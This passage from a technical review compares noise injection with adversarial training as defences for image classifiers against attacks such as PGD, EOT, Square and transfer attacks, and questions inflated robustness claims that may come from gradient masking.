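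The accuracies under the ten-step attack look too high for both defences, because single-step FGSM reduced accuracy more for both the noisy network and the adversarially trained one. This suggests that the ten-step attack was weak, although such a result is normally a warning sign of gradient masking.

The comparison may also understate adversarial training. Single-step training is the low-compute version, and in Pan and Yao's benchmark it scored about seven points lower under AutoAttack than PGD training with weight averaging. The small network reached only 74.5% clean accuracy even without a defence. Stronger networks might improve the results for both methods, so the difference between the methods matters more than the absolute figures.

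Noise worked much better with a filter. Under EOT, the filter alone added 1.0 point, noise alone added 11.8, and the two together added 18.7. Stalder and colleagues attribute this to the shape and position of the region of adversarial examples near an image. Random noise will probably knock the image out of the region if it is a thin filament, but not if it is a thick ball. A filter pulls the image back towards ordinary images, so it works when the region lies far from the original and fails when the region comes close. To defeat both, the attacker would need a region that is thick and close, which takes up more space. The theory assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged, but the real filter lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, so the argument is suggestive at best.

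Larger images may tolerate noise better. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of about 4/255, noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 raised accuracy under EOT from 11.5% to 36.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 87.4%. Adding the filter made little difference. But a strong attack should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero at this budget, and this one left it at 11.5%. Stalder and colleagues did not test adversarial training on these images.

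### L2 attacks

Adversarial training against one norm can leave a network vulnerable to attacks under another. In a linear model, L-infinity adversarial training penalises the L1 norm of the weights, which favours a few large weights over many small ones. If all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image are the same size, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can move the score by $1.74\,\|w\|_2$, while an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can move it by $0.5\,\|w\|_2$. If only 100 of the weights are non-zero and these are equal in size, the L-infinity attacker can move the score by just $0.31\,\|w\|_2$, but the L2 attacker can still move it by $0.5\,\|w\|_2$, so concentrating the weights reduces only the effect of the L-infinity attack.

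Stalder and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 budget of 0.51. Fast Adversarial Training still kept 58.6% accuracy, although it had used only L-infinity perturbations in training, while input noise kept 49.6%. This nine-point gap is much smaller than the 28-point gap under the L-infinity attack with EOT. Adding the filter raised accuracy with input noise to 65.1%, above that of adversarial training.

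It makes sense that noise does relatively well here. The randomised smoothing theorem gives a rough idea of how large a perturbation noise can handle. With a standard deviation of 0.18, a network that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, and is right on 99% of them, has a certified L2 radius of about 0.42. That is close to the L2 budget of 0.51, but far below the L2 length of the largest L-infinity perturbations at 8/255.

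However, the L2 attack took only ten steps and did not average over the noise. The longer attack with EOT more than halved the noisy network's accuracy in L-infinity, so I expect a similar attack in L2 to widen the gap again.

### Carlini-Wagner attacks

Plain noise clearly beat adversarial training only under the Carlini-Wagner attack. In tests by Stalder and colleagues, accuracy under this attack was 43.0% with input noise, 56.6% with noise and the filter, and 20.9% with Fast Adversarial Training, though the last figure varied by several points between runs.

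This attack has no fixed budget and keeps the change as small as it can, so the adversarial image lies only just past the decision boundary. That is enough to fool a deterministic network, but a noisy network draws new noise when it classifies the image, which often moves the image back across the boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that noise undid adversarial examples made with the smallest possible changes.

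An attacker who knows about the noise can raise $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. Stalder and colleagues set it to 0. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists results at several values of $\kappa$ for networks that combine noise with adversarial training. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 5 reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 16% for one network and from 83.6% to 34.8% for another. The 43.0% for noise alone would probably also fall if $\kappa$ were raised.

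The 20.9% for adversarial training also needs caution, because the attack had no budget and may have used changes larger than those the network trained to resist. The result shows that an adversarially trained network can fail outside its budget, but not that noise is more robust to changes of the same size.

### Query attacks

Square Attack compares the scores the model returns to decide whether to keep each random change. Suppose a useful change reduces the correct class's lead by 0.01, but noise gives each measurement of the lead a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.028, and the attacker recognises the useful change only 64% of the time. Averaging 25 measurements of each image raises this to 96% but requires 25 times as many queries.

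*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) measured how well this works on CIFAR-10, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of 12.75/255, about 60% larger than usual. The defences included input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02, at most about five brightness levels, and noise added to the features inside the network. The noise was weak enough that it lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.4 points.

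They also proposed random logit scaling, which multiplies all the model's scores by a single random positive number, drawn anew for each query. This leaves the predicted class, and therefore clean accuracy, unchanged, but makes the reported confidence unreliable. The scaling factor in the table ranges from 0.5 to 1,000. The table shows Square Attack's success rates on the ResNet-18, so lower is better for the defender.

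| Defence | 1 query per step, 10,000 queries | 10 queries averaged | 25 averaged | 100 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 79.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Feature noise | 70.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Random logit scaling | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded every time and needed 115 queries on average. With input noise, when the attack averaged the results of 25 queries at each step, successful attacks took about 1,300 queries and only a few percent of attacks failed.

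The pattern across the columns is uneven because averaging more queries per step leaves the attacker with fewer steps. Averaging ten queries per step did no better than using the same total number of queries on single-query steps. Averaging 100 was worse than averaging 25 against all four defences, probably because the attacker ran out of steps. The experiments also used different samples of images, so differences of a few points mean little. An attacker who tunes the amount of averaging can do better than any one column shows.

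Some attacks average over the noise without being adapted to the defence. NES estimates a gradient from 30 random changes at each step, and it succeeded 96.3% of the time against the weaker input noise. The Bandit attack, which is designed to use fewer queries, succeeded only 46.6% of the time. A defender who tested only against Bandit would badly overestimate the protection.

A larger perturbation budget also removes most of the benefit of noise. At 25.5/255, Square Attack succeeded against input and feature noise about 97% of the time or more, even without averaging. The adversarial examples still existed, and the larger budget made them easier to find despite the noise.

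How much noise helps also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) limited attackers to 1,000 queries in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Input noise of 0.01 reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 87.8% to 24.9% with an L2 budget of 1, but only from 99.4% to 80.5% with an L-infinity budget. It gave no protection against BruSLe, an attack that completely replaces a small number of pixels and succeeded 79.8% of the time without noise and 82.9% with it. Replacing a pixel presumably changes the scores by much more than this weak noise does.

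Neither team tested an adversarially trained network. In the closest comparison, Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on the public model from Mądry's group with a budget of 8/255, and it succeeded on about 39% of the images that the model had classified correctly. The smaller budget makes this test easier for the model than the ones above. But the model doesn't rely on confusing the attacker, and it has no randomness that extra queries could average away.

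Someone who only wants to hinder query attacks may not need noise either. Javeri and colleagues' deterministic defence alters the returned probabilities to mislead the attacker. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack in L-infinity succeeded 30.7% of the time against this defence, compared with 80.5% against input noise. The defence did not change any predicted class, and it adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

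Random logit scaling and this deterministic defence never change the predicted class, so any adversarial example for the original network still works. They do nothing against an attacker who has the weights, and little against one who uses only the predicted class. Input and feature noise can at least disturb attacks that use only the predicted class, as they did with the Boundary attack in Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests.

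### Transfer attacks

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained networks are unusually good for making transfer attacks. They trained 36 types of network on ImageNet with free adversarial training and compared them with ordinary versions. In the main experiment, they made adversarial examples on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each.

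The attack was momentum integrated gradients (MIG). It adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, which helps the perturbation work on different kinds of network. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, and the table gives the accuracy of the target network.

| Network used to make the examples | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
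| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by about 15 points when the attacker used an ordinary network, but adversarially trained targets did worse than ordinary ones when the attacker used an adversarially trained network. This pattern held for both convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which gives them similar weaknesses.

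The budget was four times the usual one for ImageNet, and most networks fail under perturbations that large. But the basic result also appeared at a smaller budget of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, where examples from another adversarially trained network did much more damage than examples from an ordinary one. A transfer test that uses only ordinary source networks will therefore make adversarial training look more effective than it is.

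Awad and colleagues warn that wider use of adversarial training could make transfer attacks easier for everyone. The risk comes mainly from models with public weights, since an attacker can't use the gradients of a private model. But an attacker with enough computing power can train a robust source network whatever the defenders do.

There is no comparable test for noisy activations. In principle, noise is at a disadvantage against transfer attacks, because they never use the defended network's gradients and so aren't hindered by any noise in them. Results for stochastic activation pruning fit this, since examples made on the same network without pruning did much more damage than a direct attack. A network trained with noise might resist transferred examples better, since its decision boundaries have changed too.

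### Ordinary corruptions and other changes

Training with noise protects well against random noise. In the experiments by Stalder and colleagues, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 74.5% to 31.9%. The network trained with input noise had 61.3% accuracy under this noise. Fast Adversarial Training did nearly as well, at 57.5%, although its training images contained no such noise.

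Plain noise helps much less with other kinds of damage. Preble and colleagues tested ten kinds of damage on Fashion-MNIST, with weaker noise than they used against attacks.

| Change to the image | No noise | Independent noise, equal variance | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Black square over part of the image | 46% | 44% | 78% |
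| High brightness | 57% | 44% | 84% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Correlated noise gave large improvements on every kind of damage here except elastic distortion. But the noise covariance came from the same kind of damage used in the test, so the defender had to know the kind of damage in advance. When Preble and colleagues used a covariance from a different kind of damage, most of the benefit disappeared. A defender who knows that images will be blurred could instead train on blurred images, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

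Noise strong enough to defend against white-box attacks can be too strong for ordinary image corruption. On images with moderate motion blur, correlated noise gave 70% accuracy at a variance of 0.5 per unit and 64% at a variance of 2. Under the white-box attack AutoPGD with a budget of 0.10, accuracy was 45% at the lower variance and 55% at the higher.

Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training helps on average against ordinary simulated corruptions but hurts badly in heavy fog. None of these studies tested both adversarial training and noisy activations on blur, fog or rotation, so there is no good basis for ranking the two methods on such damage.

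Some attackers don't have a norm budget. Zargarzadeh and Islam (2026), in *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection*, studied detectors that look for malware in a phone's power consumption. They hid the malware by adding harmless instructions that changed its pattern of power use, and considered both adversarial training and noise as defences. Adding noise to the detector's input requires no retraining, which suits small devices, while adversarial training requires examples of the disguised malware. Neither method's usual theory covers this attack, because extra instructions can shift a whole pattern in time instead of changing each measurement slightly.

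### A claim that noise wins by 20 points

Some papers on noisy activations report better results than adversarial training. The network proposed by Yang, Wang and colleagues, MFDV-SNN, is a striking example. It adds independent noise to the last layer of features before the final classifier and learns a separate standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each feature. Leaving out a small constant inside the logarithm, the training loss is

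$$L - \lambda_1 \sum_i \ln \sigma_i + \lambda_2 \|w\|_2^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, the middle term rewards stronger noise, and the last term penalises large weights. The logarithm makes the reward grow more and more slowly, so the noise increases gradually during training. The network trains only on clean images.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the reported accuracy was 93.7% on clean images and 79.6% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The PGD accuracy listed for TRADES on the same type of network was 56.6%. If the 79.6% figure were correct, a small network trained without adversarial examples would be more robust than the adversarially trained record holder on RobustBench, which scores 73.71% under AutoAttack.

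I don't think the result is credible as a measure of robust accuracy. The experimental set-up gives the number and size of the PGD steps but does not mention averaging over the noise. The noise also enters just before a linear classifier, as in WCA-Net, so by the same argument the noiseless network would have to classify at least 59% of the attacked images correctly. Ordinary training doesn't normally produce a network nearly that robust.

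The reward for noise may explain how the attack failed. A network can offset stronger noise by making its activations larger, since noise ten times stronger has no more effect if the activations are also ten times larger. Larger activations can also produce very large scores, which made the gradient vanish in one of the deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested. Nobody seems to have confirmed that this happens in MFDV-SNN, but dividing the scores by a constant and attacking the network with its noise switched off would be an easy test.

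Under the paper's stronger attacks, with a budget of 32/255, accuracy was 26.4% for 100-step PGD and 18.6% for Square Attack. Square Attack lowered accuracy more even though it doesn't use gradients, which also suggests gradient masking.

### Results by attack type

The next table collects the main results. Only the rows marked "Yes" compare noise and adversarial training in the same experiment. In the other rows, the networks, budgets or datasets differ, so the two figures aren't a fair way to rank the defences.

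| Attack or change | Accuracy with noise alone | Accuracy with adversarial training alone | Same experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity budget 0.1, Fashion-MNIST | 57% | 74% | Yes, Preble and colleagues |
| PGD with EOT, L-infinity budget 0.03, CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 40.3% | Yes, Stalder and colleagues |
| PGD, L2 budget 0.51, CIFAR-10 | 49.6% | 58.6% | Yes, Stalder and colleagues |
| Carlini-Wagner, no fixed budget, CIFAR-10 | 43.0% | 20.9% | Yes, Stalder and colleagues |
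| Random Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 | 61.3% | 57.5% | Yes, Stalder and colleagues |
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 (share of correct answers that survive) | 3–15% at 12.75/255, with 25 queries averaged | 61% at 8/255 | No |
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 50.8% at 4/255, CIFAR-10, with activation pruning | 48.1% at 16/255, ImageNet | No |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network | Not tested | 13.2% at 16/255, ImageNet | No |
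| Motion blur, Fashion-MNIST | 29% with plain noise, 64% with matched noise | Not tested | No |
| Heavy fog, CIFAR-10 | Not tested | 22.0–38.8% | No |

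## Does noise improve a network that has already been adversarially trained?

Noise sometimes adds a few percentage points of robust accuracy to an adversarially trained network, but most of the larger gains have shrunk or disappeared under stronger attacks. The most striking recent result, a rise from 47% to 76% on CIFAR-10, comes from a network whose gradients vary so much between runs that the published attacks were probably much weaker than the strongest possible attack.

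### Noise during training, or only afterwards

One way to combine the two methods is to put the noise inside the min-max problem, so that the network trains on attacks made in the presence of noise:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y, \xi)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the noise. The attacker must choose a single perturbation that works on average over $\xi$, because the attacker can't know in advance which noise the network will draw. Computing this average accurately would take many runs of the network, so in practice the training attack uses one or a few new draws at each step.

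The other way is to add noise to an adversarially trained network only at prediction time. This needs no extra training, but the network has not learned to handle the noise. Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*, tried this because they were interested in analogue chips, which are noisy. They multiplied the signals throughout an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by random numbers with a mean of 1. The attack images came from a second adversarially trained network. Accuracy rose from 66.52% to 67.65% when the random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.1, and fell to 63.39% when it was 0.4.

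That gain is about one image in a hundred and applies only to transferred examples. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input of a finished TRADES network, and its accuracy under a white-box attack (AutoAttack) fell from 46.99% to 39.04%. Their version of AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if the network gets it wrong once, which probably exaggerates the drop. Still, there is little reason to add noise to a robust network without further training.

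### Parametric noise injection

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, put the noise inside the training loop and let the network learn how much to use. Each value $v$ in a layer becomes

$$v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that layer's own values and $\alpha$ is a learned number, one per layer. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise is a tenth as large as the layer's normal variation. The values can be weights or activations.

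When the network trained only on ordinary images, every $\alpha$ shrank below 0.01 and accuracy under PGD was zero. With adversarial training, $\alpha$ stayed between about 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers but fell close to zero in the rest. The training attack also had to include the noise. When He and colleagues used the noise only for the weight updates and not in the attack, accuracy under PGD was only 18.11%.

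These are their results for a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.84% | No noise | 39.14% |
| With noise in the weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 31.45% |
| With noise in the activations | 85.22% | 43.83% | 33.93% |

Both noisy networks beat plain adversarial training with the noise on but did worse with it off, so training with noise had not produced more robust weights. The benefit came entirely from the noise at prediction time, which either moved images out of adversarial regions or interfered with the attack. The benefit also shrank from 6.8 to 3.0 points when He and colleagues made the network four times as wide.

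They argued that the noise was not just hindering the attack. Accuracy stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps and was still higher than with adversarial training at 100 steps. Single-step and transfer attacks did less damage than PGD, as expected. These checks are sensible, but none averages the gradient over the noise.

### Coloured noise, Learn2Perturb and random winners

Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extended the method to correlated noise, also called coloured noise. To avoid storing a full covariance matrix, they used

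$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and $V$ has only five columns. For 10,000 values this takes 60,000 numbers, compared with about 50 million for a full matrix. On ResNet-20, coloured noise in the weights raised accuracy under seven-step PGD to 48.84%, at a cost of about five points of clean accuracy. Coloured noise in the activations gave 45.47% and hardly affected clean accuracy.

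Other results from Zheltonozhskii and colleagues are less encouraging. Accuracy fell to about 33% as the number of PGD steps grew, then levelled off. They took the levelling-off as evidence of true robustness, but by then the network had lost about a third of its reported accuracy. Under a query attack, the network with coloured weight noise kept 48.91% accuracy, compared with 33.17% for plain adversarial training. Under a transfer attack, adversarial training did better, with 58.8% against 54.1% for coloured noise. Noise would produce this pattern if it mainly hindered the attacker's search. However, the transferred images came from another network with coloured noise, which probably made them more effective against the coloured-noise network.

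Much of the apparent gain from noise may also come from a poorly trained baseline. On a larger network, WRN-28-4, they listed accuracy under ten-step PGD as 38.58% for adversarial training, 53.34% for parametric noise injection and 55.76% for coloured noise, a gain of 15 to 17 points. But Ye and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain PGD adversarial training and measured 52.90% under twenty-step PGD.

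*Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) gives each activation its own noise level $\theta$ and takes a more direct approach to keeping the noise from vanishing. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise levels, with the other held fixed. The noise-level step adds a reward for noise, $\sqrt{\theta}/\tau$, where $\tau$ grows slowly during training. The slope of $\sqrt{\theta}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{\theta})$, which is 5 at $\theta = 0.01$ and 1 at $\theta = 0.25$, so the reward raises the noise levels most strongly where they are close to zero.

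On a ResNet-18, Learn2Perturb had 56.06% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 43.9% for adversarial training, and their clean accuracy was almost the same. The evaluation looked careful by the standards of 2020. Jeddi and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 80 runs at each step, which lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy only to 53.34%, compared with 48.65% for parametric noise injection under the same attack.

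*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, from 2021, replaced ReLU units with small blocks of linear units. In each block, one unit wins at random, with larger outputs more likely to win, and the others output zero. If two units have outputs of 2 and 1, a softmax gives them winning chances of 73% and 27%. Combined with PGD adversarial training, these networks reportedly achieved record robustness while keeping high clean accuracy. But a change of winner sends the signal through different weights, so the gradient can jump from run to run. Any robustness figure for such a network therefore depends heavily on how well the attack averages over the winners.

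### A smoother attack

In 2022, a re-evaluation found a weakness in these tests. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 images and found that noisy defences made it very rough. EOT gives a better estimate of the slope at one exact image, but on a rough surface that slope may be useless a short distance away. Their attack therefore averages over nearby images as well:

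$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x+\eta_i, y, \xi_j).$$

The attacker adds small random shifts $\eta_i$ to the image, and the defence adds its own noise $\xi_j$. Averaging over the shifts smooths out small bumps in the loss and leaves the overall slope, which PGD follows as usual.

| Defence (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
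| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| WCA-Net | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

Running the PGD attack for longer caused most of Learn2Perturb's drop in accuracy. Smoothing lowered the accuracy of WCA-Net, the same lead author's earlier defence, more than longer PGD did. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 without noise kept 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, so all three noisy defences did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

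The exact figures are uncertain. In the results that He and colleagues reported, parametric noise injection still beat adversarial training at 100 PGD steps, which is hard to reconcile with 31.4%. A final accuracy of 13.7% is surprisingly low for a network that includes adversarial training, so the retrained networks may have differed from the originals. But Zheltonozhskii and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own network, to about 33%, so at least part of the early gains came from attacks that stopped too soon.

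### Randomness or smoothness?

Noise makes each run unpredictable, but it also makes a ReLU unit's average response smooth, and smoothness can help by itself. In 2020, Xie and colleagues tested this with Smooth Adversarial Training, which replaces ReLU with similar functions that have no kink. One of them, GELU, outputs $u\,\Phi(u)$. The mean output of a ReLU with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 is $u\,\Phi(u) + \phi(u)$, which differs from GELU only by the small bump $\phi(u)$.

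Adversarially training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a smooth activation instead of ReLU raised its robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Xie and colleagues argue that the sudden jump in ReLU's slope makes gradients less useful during adversarial training, whereas smooth activations let the training attack find harder examples and improve the weight updates. The finished network is deterministic, so none of this gain comes from randomness confusing an attacker.

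Smoothness doesn't seem to explain the gain from parametric noise injection. If the noise had mainly improved training, the gain should have survived when He and colleagues switched the noise off, but it didn't. The test is imperfect because switching off the noise also brings back the kinks. A fairer test would be to replace each noisy unit with a deterministic unit that computes its average response, then attack the resulting network. If that network were as robust as the noisy one, the randomness would be unnecessary.

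### Noise and filtering on large robust networks

Stalder and colleagues combined adversarial training with the preprocessor they had tested on ordinary networks. It adds noise to the input and then applies a bilateral filter repeatedly. They used TRADES and synthetic images to train WideResNets with and without the preprocessor. Where it was used, it stayed on throughout training. All the networks used Swish, a smooth activation function, so smoother activations can't account for the difference between the two groups.

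| Network | Synthetic images | AutoAttack, no preprocessor | AutoAttack, with preprocessor | AutoAttack with EOT, with preprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 1 million | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 150 million without, 50 million with | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The fair comparison is between the third and last columns, because a network without noise doesn't need EOT. By that measure, the preprocessor added 4.1 points to the smallest network and 1.6 to the largest. The largest network scored 74.32% without EOT, which would have beaten the RobustBench record of 73.71%, but it scored 73.00% with EOT. Its clean accuracy was 90.12%, compared with 93.04% for the same architecture without the preprocessor. But it trained on a third as many synthetic images, so even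 a small gain could save a lot of computation. Ten passes of the filter take about 0.2% as much computation as one pass through the smallest network.

AutoAttack with EOT may still be too weak a test. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found it much less effective than a simpler EOT attack on networks that randomly transform their inputs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) identified one cause. AutoAttack accepts an adversarial example as soon as it fools the network once, but the network may classify the same image correctly when the noise changes. Checking each candidate 20 times and keeping the one the network handled worst made AutoAttack about as strong as 20-step PGD that averaged ten runs at each step.

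Stalder and colleagues concede that the filter may mask gradients at budgets above 8/255. They designed an attack that skips the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. The preprocessor still added at least 5.5 points against this attack at the usual budget, but the attack took only ten steps.

Ye and colleagues reproduced the experiment by training a WRN-28-4 with the noise and filter and a million synthetic images. They measured 59.40% under AutoAttack with 20 runs averaged per step, three points below the original 62.36% and only one point above Stalder's network without the preprocessor. Differences in training could explain some of the shortfall. Stalder and colleagues didn't train a large network with noise alone, so it's unclear how much of any gain comes from the noise rather than the filter.

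### DIGN: small adapters in a frozen network

DIGN, from November 2026, makes a much larger claim. Ye and colleagues start with a WRN-28-4 that they have already trained with TRADES, and freeze all its weights. They then insert a small adapter before each ReLU, which changes the unit's output from $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ to

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u + f_c(u)\big).$$

Each adapter $f_c$ is a tiny network with one input, two layers of eight hidden units and one output. Each of the 3,600 channels, the groups of activations that share a set of weights, has its own adapter. An adapter has 97 parameters, so together they add about 349,000, or 6% of the number in the original network. The adapters output zero at first, so the original network starts out unchanged.

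Ye and colleagues then train only the adapters, using a TRADES-style loss and adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the image. The training attack takes ten PGD steps and averages over four noise draws at each step. After training, they add 50 passes of a bilateral filter. Each prediction uses a single noisy run.

The next table compares versions of the method on CIFAR-10. The cosine measures how closely two gradients for the same image align under different noise samples. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Without noise, it is 1 by definition.

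| Version | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES network | 46.99% | 1 |
| TRADES network with noise, no adapters | 39.04% | 0.43 |
| Adapters trained and tested without noise | 45.45% | 1 |
| Whole network trained from scratch with noise and adapters | 45.95% | 0.51 |
| DIGN without filter, noise off at prediction | 37.38% | 1 |
| DIGN without filter | 69.99% | 0.00095 |
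| DIGN with filter | 76.11% | Not measured |

Neither adapters nor noise helped on its own. Training everything together from scratch, the most direct way to put noise inside the min-max loop, gave slightly lower accuracy than TRADES. The gain appeared only when gradients from different runs had almost no similarity, which is also when expectation over transformation (EOT) works worst.

If 76.11% were the true robust accuracy, a network with about six million weights and no extra data would beat the RobustBench record holder, which was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The L2 results are even more surprising. An attack with a budget of 0.5 reduced the TRADES network's accuracy from 82.19% to 58.18%, but reduced DIGN's only from 82.31% to 82.22%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 images in 200 classes, accuracy under the same attack was slightly higher than clean accuracy.

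The averaging effect of the noise can't explain this by itself. Randomised smoothing with noise of 0.1 can certify an L2 radius of 0.5 only if the classifier is wrong on no more than about three in ten million noisy copies of the input. DIGN might be robust without meeting that standard, but when an attack achieves nothing at a budget this size, a flaw in the attack is the more likely explanation.

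### How good were the gradients?

The cosines give a rough idea of how hard DIGN is to attack. If $g$ and $g'$ are gradients from two independent runs and $\mu$ is the true average gradient, then $\mathbb{E}[g \cdot g'] = \|\mu\|^2$. If all the gradients have about the same length, the mean cosine is therefore the squared length of $\mu$ as a fraction of the squared length of a single gradient. For DIGN without the filter, that fraction is about one in a thousand. Since the squared error of EOT is $V/K$, an average of 30 runs has a squared error of

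$$\frac{V}{30\,\|\mu\|^2} \approx \frac{1 - 0.00095}{30 \times 0.00095} \approx 35$$

times the signal. For the TRADES network with noise but no adapters, the same calculation gives about 0.04.

With an error that large, PGD would move a typical colour value in the right direction only about 57% of the time. Averaging 1,000 runs per step would raise this to about 84%. Repeated steps also average out some of the error. Twenty steps with 30 runs each use 600 gradients, and if the true gradient stayed the same throughout, the combined squared error would be about 1.8 times the signal. In practice, the gradient changes as PGD alters the image, so the benefit is smaller.

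Ye and colleagues measured the effect of averaging. Without the filter, accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 74.90% with five runs per step to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. Accuracy dropped by two to three points each time the number of runs doubled, and the rate of loss did not slow. Extrapolating this trend to 1,000 runs per step gives about 56%, which would still be above the original network's 46.99%. The longer AutoAttack, with 100 steps and 20 runs per step, left 69.99%, hardly less than PGD with the same number of runs. That result favours DIGN, unless AutoAttack was poorly suited to a network this random.

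The tiny cosine also has a more favourable interpretation. Ye and colleagues point out that, to a first approximation, one perturbation can raise the average loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\mu\|_1$. If the average gradient $\mu$ is small, the average loss may really be flat, and the attacker may have little to find. But this depends on the length of the individual gradients. The average gradient is about 3% as long as a single one, so if the adapters made each run's gradient 30 times longer, the average loss would be about as steep as before. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so it can't distinguish a flat average loss from a steep one.

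### Do the filter and the other attacks settle it?

Ye and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence. With the filter on, accuracy under PGD fell only from 80.49% to 79.67% as the number of runs per step rose from five to 30, and it levelled off after ten. Accuracy was 75.69% under Square Attack with 5,000 queries, each averaging 20 runs. It was 75.81% under a form of BPDA, based on Stalder's attack, that turns off the noise when computing gradients and backpropagates as if the filter did nothing.

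Two quite different attacks gave nearly the same result, which is reassuring, but both did more damage than PGD with EOT, which left accuracy at 79.57%. The BPDA attack used 20 gradients, one per step, while the EOT attack used 400. Square Attack's success is a warning sign of gradient masking. The flat curve with the filter on may therefore mean that the EOT attack had stopped making progress before reaching the true minimum.

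A better test would use adversarial examples made without the noise, because stochastic activation pruning resisted EOT but not gradients taken from the network without pruning. An attacker could make the examples on DIGN's adapted network with the noise and filter off, where it is already weak (37.38%), then turn the noise back on and count how many still work. The frozen TRADES network would be another good source of examples, since DIGN shares all its weights.

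The attacker could also average far more runs. Tramèr and colleagues recommend averaging gradients until they are stable, because an iterative attack can't succeed otherwise. Judging by the cosines, this would take about 1,000 runs per step for DIGN. Until someone runs such tests, the figure of about 76% is best treated as a loose upper bound.

### DRIFT: training gradients to disagree

In DIGN, the disagreement between gradients is a by-product of training. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025; ICLR 2026) trains for it directly. It places four small trainable filters in front of a frozen, pretrained ImageNet classifier and uses them at random. The training loss penalises the squared cosine between gradients that pass through different filters. It also trains the filters on adversarial examples made against the bare classifier, so adversarial training changes the filters but not the classifier.

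On a ResNet with a budget of 4/255, DRIFT kept 76.19% accuracy when the attacker ignored the filters. PGD with EOT reduced this to 53.78%, and AutoAttack with EOT to 50.12%. Guesmi and Shafique emphasise their result of 60.19% against PGD with both BPDA and EOT, but that attack was weaker here, so the lower figures are the better guide to DRIFT's robustness.

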